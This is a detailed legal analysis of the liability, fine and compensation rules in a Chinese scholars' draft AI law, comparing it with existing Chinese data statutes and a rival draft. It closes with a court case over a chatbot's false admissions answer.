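# Liability, Penalties and Remedies in Zhou Hui's Model AI Law for China

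## The draft, its authors and the people it would bind

The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (人工智能示范法, "Model AI Law") is a proposal for a Chinese statute on artificial intelligence and has no legal force. A group of scholars led by Zhou Hui, a law researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), published the first version in August 2023 and reached version 3.0 in 2025. The draft covers the whole field, from public computing power to ethics reviews. One chapter sets out who pays, who imposes penalties, and when the company is excused if it breaks the rules or an AI system harms someone.

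China has no general AI statute. For now, liability, penalties and remedies are covered by older laws, such as the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL, in force since November 2021), and by a few regulations on particular kinds of AI. Judges have also had guidance from the Supreme People's Court on disputes involving AI (the SPC Opinions) since 7 September 2026.

### Zhou Hui and the drafting group

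Zhou is deputy director of the office for cyber and information law at the CASS Institute of Law. He chaired the CASS research project on AI ethics review and regulation that produced version 1.0. The drafting group has always included people from outside the institute. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists thirty drafters. Four of them, Zhu Lingfeng, Wang Xiang, Di Xingsi and Zhu Yue, also co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues), a survey that compares the draft with its main rival. The survey lists Zhu Lingfeng as a company's data protection officer and Wang Xiang as a staff member of the National Information Center, while the other two teach law. This overlap is relevant wherever the survey praises the draft.

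Some scholars' drafts in China feed directly into the official bill and others come to nothing, as Graham Webster notes in introducing DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum run from Stanford University. A CASS team under another scholar, Zhou Hanhua, finished a draft privacy law in 2005 at a government office's request, but the effort then stalled for years and little of that text appears in the PIPL of 2021. Wang and colleagues cite the same law as proof that experts shape legislation. Both accounts can be right, since experts may influence a process even when little of their early text survives. The explanation that came with version 1.0 of the Model AI Law offered the draft only as a reference for lawmakers, so the draft is better evidence of what some influential scholars want than of what China will enact.

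### The official law in late 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Its plan for 2026 calls for faster "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese statutes, published its own plan on the same day, 11 May. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes that plan as saying that the responsible bodies are to continue research and drafting, and that the committee will take up the result as circumstances allow. AI legislation is therefore a preparatory item with no date for a first reading.

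The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has twice promised to speed up work on an AI law. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported the first promise on 31 July, and the agency repeated it on 3 November. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no unified national statute on AI. On 6 November, the Standing Committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, Antarctic activities and public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors, and ratified an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no general AI law among the day's votes.

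### Four versions

Wang and colleagues give exact dates for the first three versions. The liability rules changed as follows:

- Version 1.0 (15 August 2023) set the frame: fines for breaches, and compensation for harm unless the developer or provider proves that it was not at fault.
- Version 1.1 (7 September 2023) was an update after three weeks. The law firm summary Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) mentions recommendations on allocating legal liability, but no specific change to them.
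- Version 2.0 (16 April 2024) added a due-diligence exemption, meaning relief for someone who carried out their duties with proper care, and lighter liability on certain conditions for those who offer AI free and open source.
- Version 3.0 (29 March 2025) added a safe harbor for generative AI, a rule that frees a company from liability if it meets stated conditions.

Zhou explained the 2.0 changes in *人工智能法* (2024), a symposium by eight Chinese researchers, including 杨 (Yang) and 张 (Zhang). 杨 (Yang) reported in *智能向善的新解法* that version 3.0 was launched at a forum of the China Law Society's network and information law branch. A multilingual edition followed on 28 June 2025. Version 3.0 is the latest known.

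Apart from whistleblower protections and new rights for end users in version 3.0, the known changes to liability since 2023 have favored companies. Some addressed specific complaints. Qiheng Chen objected in the DigiChina forum that version 1.0 treated open-source models like any others, although their makers may lack the money for ongoing compliance work. Version 2.0 addressed his objection.

### Developers, providers and users

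The draft assigns liability by role. *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which Concordia AI translated for DigiChina, defines three of these roles in Article 71. A developer (研发者, "researcher and developer" in the translation) is a person or organisation that *only* does research and development work, such as designing algorithms, labelling data, or training and testing models. A provider (提供者) supplies AI, or technical support for it, either commercially or to the public, so a free public chatbot has a provider too. A user (使用者) uses AI in accordance with its nature and purpose.

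Because of the word "only", a laboratory that trains a model and also sells access to it is, on a strict reading, a provider and not a developer. It would then be exempt from the special duties that Article 43 places on developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build), including setting up an oversight body made up mainly of outsiders and publishing a yearly social responsibility report. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted to exempt the biggest laboratories. They probably meant a company to be responsible in each role it takes on, a reading supported by Article 7, which ties responsibility to the activity of developing, providing or using.

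Because the draft's definition of a provider covers "technical support", a firm that supplies the model behind another company's app plausibly counts as a provider too. Chen thought the draft divided responsibilities more clearly than the 2023 rules on generative AI, which treat upstream and downstream firms alike as service providers. The draft puts most duties on the market-facing firm but requires the developer to help with explanations and risk evaluation. Chen believed this would stop developers from using contract terms or trade secrets to avoid responsibility.

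Users mostly get rights rather than duties. The chapter on obligations binds developers and providers, as do the main clauses on fines and compensation. Someone who uses AI for a purpose it was never meant for, such as a fraudster with a voice-cloning tool, arguably falls outside the definition of a user, and criminal law would have to deal with that person. The person harmed is not always the user either. When an employer screens job applicants with a system it bought, the employer is the user and a rejected applicant has no role in the scheme, though the compensation article does extend to "affected individuals". Version 2.0 added specific duties for state bodies and platform operators.

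On paper, Article 2 extends the law to activity abroad that affects China's national security, its public interests, or the rights of people and organisations in China. Article 41 requires foreign developers and providers to appoint a representative in China.

### Permits for some, filing for the rest

The negative list names the AI products and services that may be developed or provided only with a government permit. Nothing on it is banned outright. Under Article 23 of version 1.0, the regulator would draw up the list by weighing how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how much damage would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or misused it.

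A company needs the permit before it starts development. The applicant must be a legal person established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, so a foreign company would have to work through a Chinese entity. The regulator makes a first check within ten working days and decides within 45 days, which it may extend by ten. If the technology, the use or the group of users changes in a way that alters the risk, the holder must apply again. Providers on the list must also keep technical documentation, run a quality management system, and ensure that a human can step in at any time while the system runs on its own. The regulator may suspend the permit after a major security incident or after repeated incidents or penalties, and may revoke it if the problems continue.

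Providers of anything not on the list only need to file. Within ten working days of launch, they submit their contact details, the types of algorithm they use and their own safety assessment. Version 2.0 narrowed this requirement. By Zhou's account in 杨 and colleagues, only providers above a certain number of users would file, and pure developers would be exempt. Zhou chose a list over graded risk tiers on the grounds that tiers with unclear boundaries would unsettle business plans and raise compliance costs.

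Whether a list is any clearer depends on its contents, which version 1.0 does not specify. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI and the lawyer Mingli Shi both pressed this point in the DigiChina forum, and Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back technology just as much. The gap directly affects liability. A company that launches a medical chatbot without seeking approval has either broken the permit rule or done nothing wrong until its filing falls due, depending on whether the chatbot is on the list. Article 73 would reduce this uncertainty a little by requiring the regulator to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect.

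### The AI authority

The regulator would be a new body, called the National AI Office in Version 1.0 and the AI authority in this report. It would write the rules, grant permits, receive complaints, investigate breaches and impose fines. Provincial and large-city offices would work under national rules in their own areas. Zhou wants a single body to prevent several agencies from claiming the same subject, a problem Chinese lawyers call "nine dragons governing water".

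Shi doubted that creating an office would be enough. The PIPL gave the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, a coordinating role over privacy, yet supervision stayed split among the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and others. Shi concluded that the new authority would need explicit powers of investigation and enforcement, and that the law would also have to cut back the powers of existing agencies. Version 1.0 outlines powers for the new authority but does little to limit those of other departments, providing only that they cooperate closely.

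### Duties whose breach has consequences

Four duties in version 1.0 matter most for liability.

Under Article 33, developers and providers must test AI for security before putting it into use or on the market, and must keep it traceable so that they can locate the cause of an accident. Oddly, the general clause on fines covers duties only from Article 34 onward, so it imposes no fine for failing to test. That failure could still count against the company if a victim sues.

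Article 34 sets out who must be notified of a security incident. The developer must act at once and tell the providers. The provider must also act at once, and must tell users and the authorities what happened, how far the effects reach and what users can do to limit the damage. It need not tell users if its measures effectively prevent real harm to them, but the AI authority can still require it to. The provider must also alert the developer. If the developer finds that the fault arose during development, it must warn every other provider and suspend the product or take it down until the problem is fixed. The article requires action "immediately" or "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline in hours or days.

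Article 38 requires providers to identify, assess and control risks before launch and during use, and to keep the records for at least three years. Developers must manage risks in their own work and share records with providers, subject to trade secrets. The paragraph on developers ends by repeating the three-year rule, but it again names providers. This looks like a slip, and it is also in the Chinese original. Read literally, the article sets no fixed period for developers to keep their own records, which could matter a great deal to a company that later has to prove it was careful.

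Article 46 requires each provider to audit its input data, models and outputs at least once every two years, but developers have no such duty.

### Three kinds of liability, three standards of fault

If a provider neglects a known flaw and its health chatbot leaks patients' histories, it could face three kinds of liability at once. Under administrative liability, the AI authority, acting as the state's regulator, could order the provider to fix the flaw, fine it or halt the service. Under civil liability, patients can sue for compensation, which a fine paid to the state does not by itself provide. Criminal liability arises only if the conduct is a crime, in which case a prosecutor brings the case and individuals may go to prison.

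In civil cases the outcome often turns on who has to prove what. Chinese law has three standards:

- Ordinary fault liability is the default, and the injured person must prove that the defendant was at fault. A pedestrian whom a cyclist knocks down has to show that the cyclist was careless.
- Presumed fault reverses the burden. If a flowerpot falls from a balcony and injures someone, the occupant pays unless the occupant can prove proper care.
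- No-fault liability makes care irrelevant. A dog's keeper pays for a bite however careful the keeper was, with a narrow exception where the victim brought it about deliberately or through gross negligence.

Courts may apply presumed fault or no-fault liability only where a statute provides for it, so an AI law could change results that judges cannot change alone. Version 1.0 applies presumed fault to both developers and providers, whether or not the AI is on the negative list. The Chinese law article *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, on who should be liable for harm from AI applications, argues that a single standard is too rigid. It proposes no-fault liability for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited risk and ordinary fault for low risk. Zhang and Yang, with other academics, put forward the main rival to Zhou's text, the Scholars' Draft, in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic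 of China* on 16 March 2024. That draft also varies the standard, with presumed fault for "critical AI" and ordinary fault for the rest.

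## Fines, orders and other administrative penalties

Under Article 61, the general penalty clause of version 1.0, the AI authority could penalize a company for breaching any duty the article covers, even if no one has been harmed.

### The general clause

For an ordinary breach, the authority orders the company to correct it and to suspend or stop offering the product, issues a warning, and confiscates any illegal gains. It adds a fine of up to 1 million yuan only if the company refuses to make the correction. For example, a provider that skipped its two-yearly audit but carried one out when ordered to would pay no fine.

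Read literally, though, Article 61 would require the same provider to take its product off the market, because it lists the suspension order next to the warning without reserving it for dangerous cases. The matching clause in the PIPL limits that order to apps that process personal data unlawfully. The drafters seem to have dropped the limit when they adapted the sentence, and they probably meant the authority to choose from the list. Article 54 supports this reading because it lets a company that the authority has called in over a risk or an incident keep operating if it promises to fix the problem by a deadline and can effectively prevent harm.

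In serious cases, the maximum fine rises to 50 million yuan (about US$7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue, on top of the correction order and confiscation. The authority may also suspend the company's business, or ask the responsible agencies to revoke its permits or business license. The draft does not define "serious".

Managers and other staff who are directly responsible pay separate fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for an ordinary breach and 100,000 to 1 million yuan for a serious one. The punctuation leaves it unclear whether the lower personal fine also depends on the company's refusal to correct the breach.

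Article 61 gives all these powers to the national authority alone, although Article 12 also creates provincial and city offices. Read literally, Article 61 would require the national authority in Beijing to issue every warning itself.

### Three companies, three ceilings

Article 61 puts "or" between the two limits for serious cases without specifying which applies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also uses a 4% limit, specifies that the higher amount applies. The Chinese wording probably has the same effect. The PIPL also uses "or", and its fixed limit is 50 million yuan. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration, citing that law among others, fined the ride-hailing company Didi far more than that, 8.026 billion yuan.

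On that reading, the maximum fines on a company would be:

| Revenue in the previous year | 4% of revenue | Serious breach (Article 61) | No permit (Article 63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion yuan | 400 million | 400 million | 400 million |
| 500 million yuan | 20 million | 50 million | 20 million |
| None | 0 | 50 million | 0 |

The percentage limit exceeds the fixed limit of 50 million yuan once a company's revenue passes 1.25 billion yuan. Below that, the fixed limit applies, and it is a larger share of revenue the smaller the company is. It equals a tenth of the middle company's revenue and could put the start-up out of business.

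The draft does not specify whose revenue counts. If only the revenue of the legal entity that broke the rule counts, a technology group could put its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales and keep the group's other income out of the calculation.

### What the authority must weigh

Article 62 requires proportionate fines and lists what the authority must consider in setting the amount:

- the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, how far its effects spread and how much damage it did
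- whether the company acted intentionally or negligently
- whether it took steps that reduced the possible damage
- whether it notified the AI authority as the law requires
- whether it had reasonable and effective organizational and technical measures to manage AI risks
- whether it followed standards on AI and security, or held relevant certifications
- its earlier violations
- any aggravating or mitigating factors in other laws

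Most of this closely resembles Article 83 of the GDPR. The list does not weight the factors, and it omits the company's size and ability to pay, so the start-up in the table must rely on the general principle of proportionality.

Article 62 also borrows the European idea that a fine can supplement *or replace* an order to correct a breach. Replacing the order fits badly with the rest of the draft, because Article 61 allows a fine for an ordinary breach only after the company has refused to obey such an order. It also fits badly with China's Administrative Penalty Law, the general statute on how agencies punish, which requires an agency that imposes a penalty to order a correction too.

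### Missing permits and false filings

Article 63 covers companies that develop or provide AI on the negative list without a permit or beyond the scope of their permit. The authority orders them to stop and fines them up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. For a large company, this is tougher than Article 61 because the fine does not require a refusal to make corrections or serious circumstances.

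The maximum fine under Article 63 is zero for a company without revenue, because the article sets no fixed amount as an alternative. It also doesn't provide for personal fines or confiscation. This is a serious gap, since companies need a permit before they start development, when a new laboratory may have nothing to sell. The authority could still order the laboratory to stop. It might also use Article 61 if the laboratory had neglected the documentation and quality duties that Articles 42 and 50 place on negative-list companies, provided those duties apply to a company that never obtained a permit. The drafters could close the gap by copying the 50 million yuan limit into Article 63.

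Article 64 covers providers that obtain a filing by hiding information or submitting false materials. The authority revokes the filing, issues a warning and publicly criticizes the provider. In serious cases it also orders the provider to suspend "information updates" and fines it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Suspending information updates makes more sense for a news feed than for a medical chatbot, and the sanction probably came from China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which contain a very similar clause.

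The English translation at DigiChina omits the article's second paragraph. In the Chinese text, the authority also cancels the filing of a provider that ends its service without deregistering, or that has received a penalty such as the closure of its website or the loss of its business license.

Compared with the fines in Article 61, these amounts give providers a reason to file false information rather than not file at all. A provider that never files breaches Article 44 and risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct this, or up to 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue if the case is serious. If it files false information, it risks only 100,000 yuan under Article 64. The authority could argue that a false filing also breaches Article 44, but the provider would answer that Article 64 is the specific rule and should prevail.

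### Credit records, police penalties and officials

Under Article 65, violations go on the offender's credit record and become public, in line with existing laws on such records. The article makes no exception for small breaches and sets no date for removing an entry. For a company that sells to banks or government departments, a public entry could easily cost more than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

Article 68 creates no new offenses. If a breach also violates the law on public order, the police can impose their own penalties, including short detention. If the breach amounts to a crime, prosecutors proceed under criminal law.

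Finally, Article 70 covers officials. When a state body fails in its duties, its superior or the AI authority orders it to correct the failure, and the people directly responsible face discipline. Officials who neglect their duties, abuse their powers or act for private gain also face discipline if their conduct is not a crime. The article's final paragraph protects enforcement staff whose conduct does not legally count as an enforcement fault. The article sets no fine for the state body.

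### Wrong article numbers

Version 1.0 contains several faulty cross-references, including an important one in Article 61, which sets penalties for breaches of Articles 34 to 51. That range omits the testing duty in Article 33 and includes Article 51, which lists the AI authority's own responsibilities. The chapter on the duties of developers and providers runs from Article 33 to Article 50, one article earlier at each end, so this is almost certainly a numbering error.

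Including Article 51 does no harm, since it sets out the regulator's duties, which a company cannot breach. Leaving out Article 33 is worse, because an agency in China needs a legal basis for a penalty, and a company fined simply for failing to test would have a good case for overturning the fine. The authority could still penalize some companies with untested products under related duties, such as risk management (Article 38) or security evaluation (Article 39).

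Article 63 punishes violations of Article 32, but Article 32 only gives the public a right to ask the authority about activities on the negative list. The permit duty is in Article 24. The Chinese text of Article 63 also calls the statute "these provisions" (本规定) instead of "this law" (本法), which suggests that the drafters adapted it from a regulation without fully revising it. The missing paragraph of Article 64 has a similar error, citing Article 42 for the duty to deregister, which is in Article 49.

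It is unclear whether the drafters later corrected these numbers. Neither the summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) nor the one Zhou and colleagues published with version 3.0 mentions a correction, but both are too general to rule one out.

### Compared with data and cybersecurity law

The drafters plainly worked from Article 66 of the PIPL. In Prighter's translation, *Chapter VII (Art. 66 - 71)*, that article has the same limits of 1 million yuan in the lower tier and 50 million in the upper one, the same lower personal fines and the same power to suspend business. Two differences favor AI companies. The PIPL's percentage is 5%, so the company with revenue of 10 billion yuan could be fined up to 500 million instead of 400 million. The PIPL also lets regulators bar responsible individuals from senior posts for a time, which Article 61 does not.

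China's other two main data statutes set much lower maximum fines. The Data Security Law of 2021 caps fines at 2 million yuan for neglecting its data protection duties. Its highest maximum, 10 million yuan, applies to breaches of the rules on "core data" that harm national security and to serious cases of unlawfully sending important data abroad. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the Cybersecurity Law's maximum for neglecting security duties to 10 million yuan. Before then, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), it was 1 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and 100,000 yuan for other network operators.

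The new fines rise in steps, according to the translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. An ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties risks a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan straight away, and 50,000 to 500,000 if it refuses to correct the failure or causes harm. The fine is 500,000 to 2 million for a large-scale data leak, and 2 million to 10 million for exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. These amounts don't depend on revenue. For the company with 10 billion yuan in revenue, the highest fine would be 0.1% of a year's sales, compared with 4% under the Model AI Law.

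The Cybersecurity Law is stricter than the draft because regulators can fine a company for a first failure, without waiting for it to refuse a correction order. It also sets minimum fines, whereas Article 61 of the draft sets only a maximum for companies. The amended law also allows leniency, since its new Article 73 applies the general rules on reducing or waiving penalties (CCTV News, 2026).

The maximum personal fine under the amended law is 1 million yuan, the same as in the draft. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, where Zhou Hui also works, told CCTV News that responsibility used to stop at the company or the post but now extends to the individual, which should make security staff more diligent. The draft's personal fines presumably have the same rationale.

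The Cybersecurity Law provides stronger measures against offenders abroad than the draft does. Since the amendment, the authorities can impose sanctions such as asset freezes when any activity abroad endangers China's cybersecurity and has grave consequences. Article 59 of the draft would let the AI authority publicly list foreign organizations or individuals whose AI activities harm Chinese citizens or national security, and restrict or ban their AI work in China.

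### When one act breaks several laws

Suppose the provider of the leaking health chatbot has revenue of 10 billion yuan. By leaving a known flaw unfixed, it has broken the PIPL, the Cybersecurity Law and Article 34 of the draft. The maximum fines would be 500 million yuan under the PIPL, 2 million under the Cybersecurity Law and 400 million under the draft, for a total of 902 million.

Article 29 of the Administrative Penalty Law bars an agency from fining the same party twice for the same unlawful act. If the act breaks several rules that each carry a fine, the higher fine applies. The provider would therefore risk a fine of 500 million yuan under the PIPL.

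The PIPL's maximum fine for a serious breach is at least as high as the draft's at every level of revenue, so the draft would not raise the maximum fine for an act that also seriously breaches the PIPL. The draft's fines would matter mainly where the PIPL does not apply, for example when a provider skips an audit or hides from users that they are talking to a machine.

This protection covers only fines for the same act. A regulator could argue that leaving the flaw open and failing to tell patients about the leak were separate acts. Even for a single act, a company could still face a suspension order under one law and confiscation under another.

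Chinese regulators already handle cases of this kind. Jin Xin (2026), in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, described a Beijing company whose app collected data on which other apps users installed and removed, even when they were not using any of its functions. The app also required unnecessary access to storage when users uploaded AI avatars. The internet regulator found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law and the PIPL, ordered a correction, issued a warning and imposed a fine. Mondaq's *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability* notes that the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added cross-references between the data statutes to avoid overlaps.

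A cross-reference helps less when different agencies enforce the laws. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, the agency that opens a case first handles it, and a common superior settles any dispute the agencies cannot resolve. A new AI authority would often be second to open a case, since the Cyberspace Administration already enforces rules on apps and personal data.

In the DigiChina forum in 2023, the lawyer Hunter Dorwart asked how the new authority would share enforcement with the Cyberspace Administration and the newly formed data bureau, and warned that duplicate filings and security assessments would complicate compliance. Dorwart also noted that the PIPL already restricted automated decisions that harm individuals, but knew of no case of regulators enforcing those rules. Qiheng Chen thought that drawing the authority's boundaries would first require answering the harder question of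 which AI harms existing laws cannot deal with.

Later Chinese papers describe similar problems. In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) list the lack of a clearly designated regulator as one of five problems in Chinese AI legislation, and propose closer coordination between central and local bodies. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang Yi (2026) finds that China's scattered AI rules leave some matters unregulated and put others under duplicate supervision by several agencies. The Model AI Law would fill some of those gaps, but it could also add another regulator where agencies already overlap.

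## Compensation for harm, the burden of proof and other remedies

Article 66 of version 1.0 would give people whom an AI system harms a right to compensation. A developer or provider would have to pay if:

- its AI infringed someone's rights and interests and caused damage
- it failed to fulfill a duty under the law
- it cannot prove that it was not at fault.

The article's first paragraph protects 个人权益, which means the rights and interests of individuals and is broad enough to include property. DigiChina's translation, "personal rights and interests", might suggest only interests such as privacy and reputation. The Chinese term seems to exclude companies, but the article's second paragraph also counts the losses of "organizations". If a faulty AI agent deleted a firm's customer records, the firm would rely on the second paragraph to claim its losses, and the provider would rely on the first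 to argue that companies aren't covered.

### Who must prove the breach

Article 66 expressly reverses the burden of proof only for fault. Chinese courts normally require claimants to prove the facts that give rise to liability. Breach of a duty appears to be one of those facts, so a court would probably require the victim to prove it.

That would remove much of the benefit. Suppose a tutoring app gives a child dangerous instructions for a chemistry experiment. The parents would have to show that the provider neglected its risk management under Article 38, and the proof would be in the provider's files. If they found it, they would hardly need the presumption, because a company that neglects a legal duty is usually at fault.

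The other reading treats breach as part of fault, so the company must prove that it complied with the law. This reading fits the article's origin better. The drafters took most of the wording from Article 69 of the PIPL, under which a company that handles personal data must pay for harm unless it proves that it was not at fault. Article 69 has no separate condition about breach. The drafters added one, perhaps only to connect liability with the duties in their own law. Adding a sentence that requires the company to prove compliance would remove the ambiguity.

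On either reading, victims must still prove that they suffered harm and that the AI caused it. With an opaque system, that can be harder than proving fault.

Version 2.0 moved the rule to Article 70 and kept presumed fault, as Xu Wei (2025) notes in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, an article on damages for harm from generative AI. *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (Global Times, 2024) reported additions on open source, intellectual property and training data, but none on the burden of proof. The summary of version 3.0 by Zhou and colleagues mentions the new safe harbor but no change to the fault standard, so presumed fault probably still applies outside the safe harbor.

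### Several companies, one injury

Article 66 covers both developers and providers but does not divide liability between them. If a flaw in a base model and careless deployment by an app company both contribute to an injury, the article does not specify whether the victim can collect full compensation from one of them, or whether the one that pays can then recover a share from the other. Article 7 makes each responsible for its own activities, which suggests separate shares. The Civil Code would fill some of the gap. When separate wrongful acts combine to cause one injury, each party normally pays according to its responsibility, or an equal share if a court cannot determine that.

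Article 66 does not cover users, so a hospital that ignores a diagnostic tool's warnings would face only the Civil Code's ordinary rule, under which the patient must prove fault. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025), in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, argue that users' duties should depend on who they are. Most would have to label AI content and check results, while professional users in high-risk settings would also have to manage risks, control the quality of input data and maintain the system.

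In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, an article on how companies that run foundation models manage safety risks, Zhou Hui (2024) gives three reasons why accountability and remedies fail. AI decisions are opaque and many parties take part in training and deployment, so it is hard to trace an error to one of them. Existing law gives little guidance on measuring losses or on the scope and form of compensation. Victims often find the available procedures complicated, slow and unpredictable.

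In the article, Zhou says legislation should define the harm AI causes and settle who is liable, under which fault standard and through which procedure, but doesn't choose a standard or propose a way to split liability. Zhou cites version 2.0 for the duties it places on foundation model developers and the rival Scholars' Draft for clarifying legal liability, and both descriptions are fair. Version 1.0 has a fault standard but leaves open much of what Zhou says a law should settle.

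### How much the victim would receive

Article 66 would base damages on either the victim's loss or the company's gain. If both are hard to determine, the court would set an amount according to the circumstances. The PIPL uses the same method, and Article 1182 of the Civil Code has a similar one for financial loss from violations of personality rights, such as reputation and privacy.

Xu Wei expects the court's estimate to become the normal method of setting compensation in generative AI cases. Most people have never sold the use of their name or voice, so they cannot show that they lost a fee. The company's gain means only the extra profit it made from the victim's rights, which is hard to separate from the revenue of a chatbot with millions of users.

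Xu also expects the awards to be modest, because providers usually act negligently rather than deliberately and typically only the person in the conversation sees a harmful answer. In a copyright case over images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, the Guangzhou Internet Court awarded 10,000 yuan, including expenses. The point about small audiences is weaker when a model repeats the same falsehood to thousands of people.

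Xu proposes a fixed range of damages for violations of personality rights by generative AI, so that victims don't have to prove an amount. During the drafting of the PIPL, some people suggested 500 to 1,000 yuan per victim, but lawmakers worried about the total payout after a large leak. Xu thinks this is less of a concern for generative AI, because a chatbot rarely harms many people at once.

Article 66 covers "tort liability such as compensation", so a court could also order other remedies. For a false statement about someone, Xu recommends that the provider send a correction to the users who saw it, or publish one on a dedicated page if the provider cannot identify those users.

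### The law in force

Articles 1165 and 1166 of the Civil Code allow presumed fault and no-fault liability only where a statute provides for them, so the current standard depends on how the harm came about. If a company misuses someone's data, it is presumed to be at fault under the PIPL. Someone injured by a defective household robot can rely on no-fault liability under Article 1202, which covers defective products. A person who acts on a chatbot's bad advice normally has to prove fault.

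Article 66 would most help the person who received bad advice. It might hurt the person injured by the robot, because the draft does not explain how its rule relates to product liability. The manufacturer could argue that the AI law applies because it is newer and more specific, and that the company took proper care. The drafters probably did not want that result, and a sentence preserving product liability would prevent it.

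The SPC Opinions confirm ordinary fault as the default for harm involving AI unless existing law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it carries, what the parties did to prevent harm and how far they could foresee and control it. Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions are a policy document and create no new law. They therefore leave the PIPL's presumption in place, and Article 66 would override them if the legislature enacted it.

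The Opinions also contain an evidence rule for copyright cases. According to Zhao, a court may require a developer that denies infringement to produce evidence about its data sources, training records and the model's operation. Under an ordinary fault rule, a victim who can obtain such records can prove fault more easily.

### The Scholars' Draft

The Scholars' Draft, in CSET's translation, presumes fault only for critical AI. This category covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. Other laws can add to the list. For all other AI, the provider is liable if it failed to fulfill its duties under the draft.

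For critical AI, the draft does not mention breach, so a victim would be better off than under the stricter reading of Article 66. The draft also covers several points that Article 66 leaves open. Users are liable when they are at fault. A victim can choose product liability where the provider is also the producer and seller. A foundation model provider shares full liability with a company building on its model if the provider knew or should have known of the company's illegal activity and did nothing, unless the model is open source. Victims can claim punitive damages in serious cases where someone knew of a major safety risk and ignored it. They can also claim directly from an insurer if the provider or user has cover.

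Wang and colleagues call the Model AI Law centralized and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft flexible and friendlier to innovation. The contrast is less clear on compensation. The Model AI Law applies presumed fault to more systems, but the Scholars' Draft gives the victim of a dangerous system more ways to obtain compensation.

### Should the company have to prove its care?

The main argument for presumed fault is that the company has the test results, training records and logs, while the victim may have nothing but a screenshot. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, makes the same point for a model bill in the United States: "Victims can't prove what they can't see." It concludes that frontier AI companies should face no-fault liability, because it doesn't trust them to take reasonable care. The evidence problem alone justifies only making the company prove that it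 took care. A careful company should be able to do this, since the draft already requires providers to keep risk records for three years and to maintain automatic logs.

Hong Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would keep ordinary fault as the general rule and use presumptions sparingly. Wu would address opacity through transparency duties and rules on disclosing evidence. Wu's proposal is probably the best objection to Article 66. If the problem is that the company holds the documents, a court can order it to hand them over without also making it lose whenever the evidence is unclear.

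Disclosure works only if the documents exist and the victim knows what to ask for. Outside copyright, Chinese courts can already order a party to produce documents it controls, but the applicant must name the document or describe its contents. A victim would struggle to do this for an internal safety test. If the company never ran one, the victim must persuade the judge, under ordinary fault liability, that a careful company would have done so. Under presumed fault, the company must prove that it was not at fault despite the missing test.

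Xu Rongling (2025), in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正*, objects to tying compensation to the risk level of the technology. Xu argues that regulators should deal with risks to the public interest, while tort law should set its standards according to the kind of right at stake. Xu also finds that the Chinese expert drafts lean toward the EU's risk tiers while leaving liability vague. The objection applies more strongly to the Scholars' Draft, since the Model AI Law applies one standard to all AI. Still, Xu could fairly ask why a victim should face a lighter burden of proof just because careless advice came from software rather than a person.

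The courts worry about harming innovation. The Supreme People's Court chose ordinary fault to avoid excessive liability while the technology and the industry are young. Xiao Wan, a judge at the Hangzhou Internet Court, has warned of a "chilling effect" from no-fault liability, not from presumed fault. For a careful company, presumed fault mostly means keeping records and paying legal fees. That burden could matter to a start-up but would matter much less to a large laboratory.

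### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou court had decided what it called China's first case over an AI "hallucination", a confident but false answer. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) reports that in June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university and received inaccurate information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after the user supplied admissions information from the university's website, and then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

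The court held that the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as anyone's agent. The company had not used the model to make offers and had never indicated that it would be bound by the chatbot's output, and users could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

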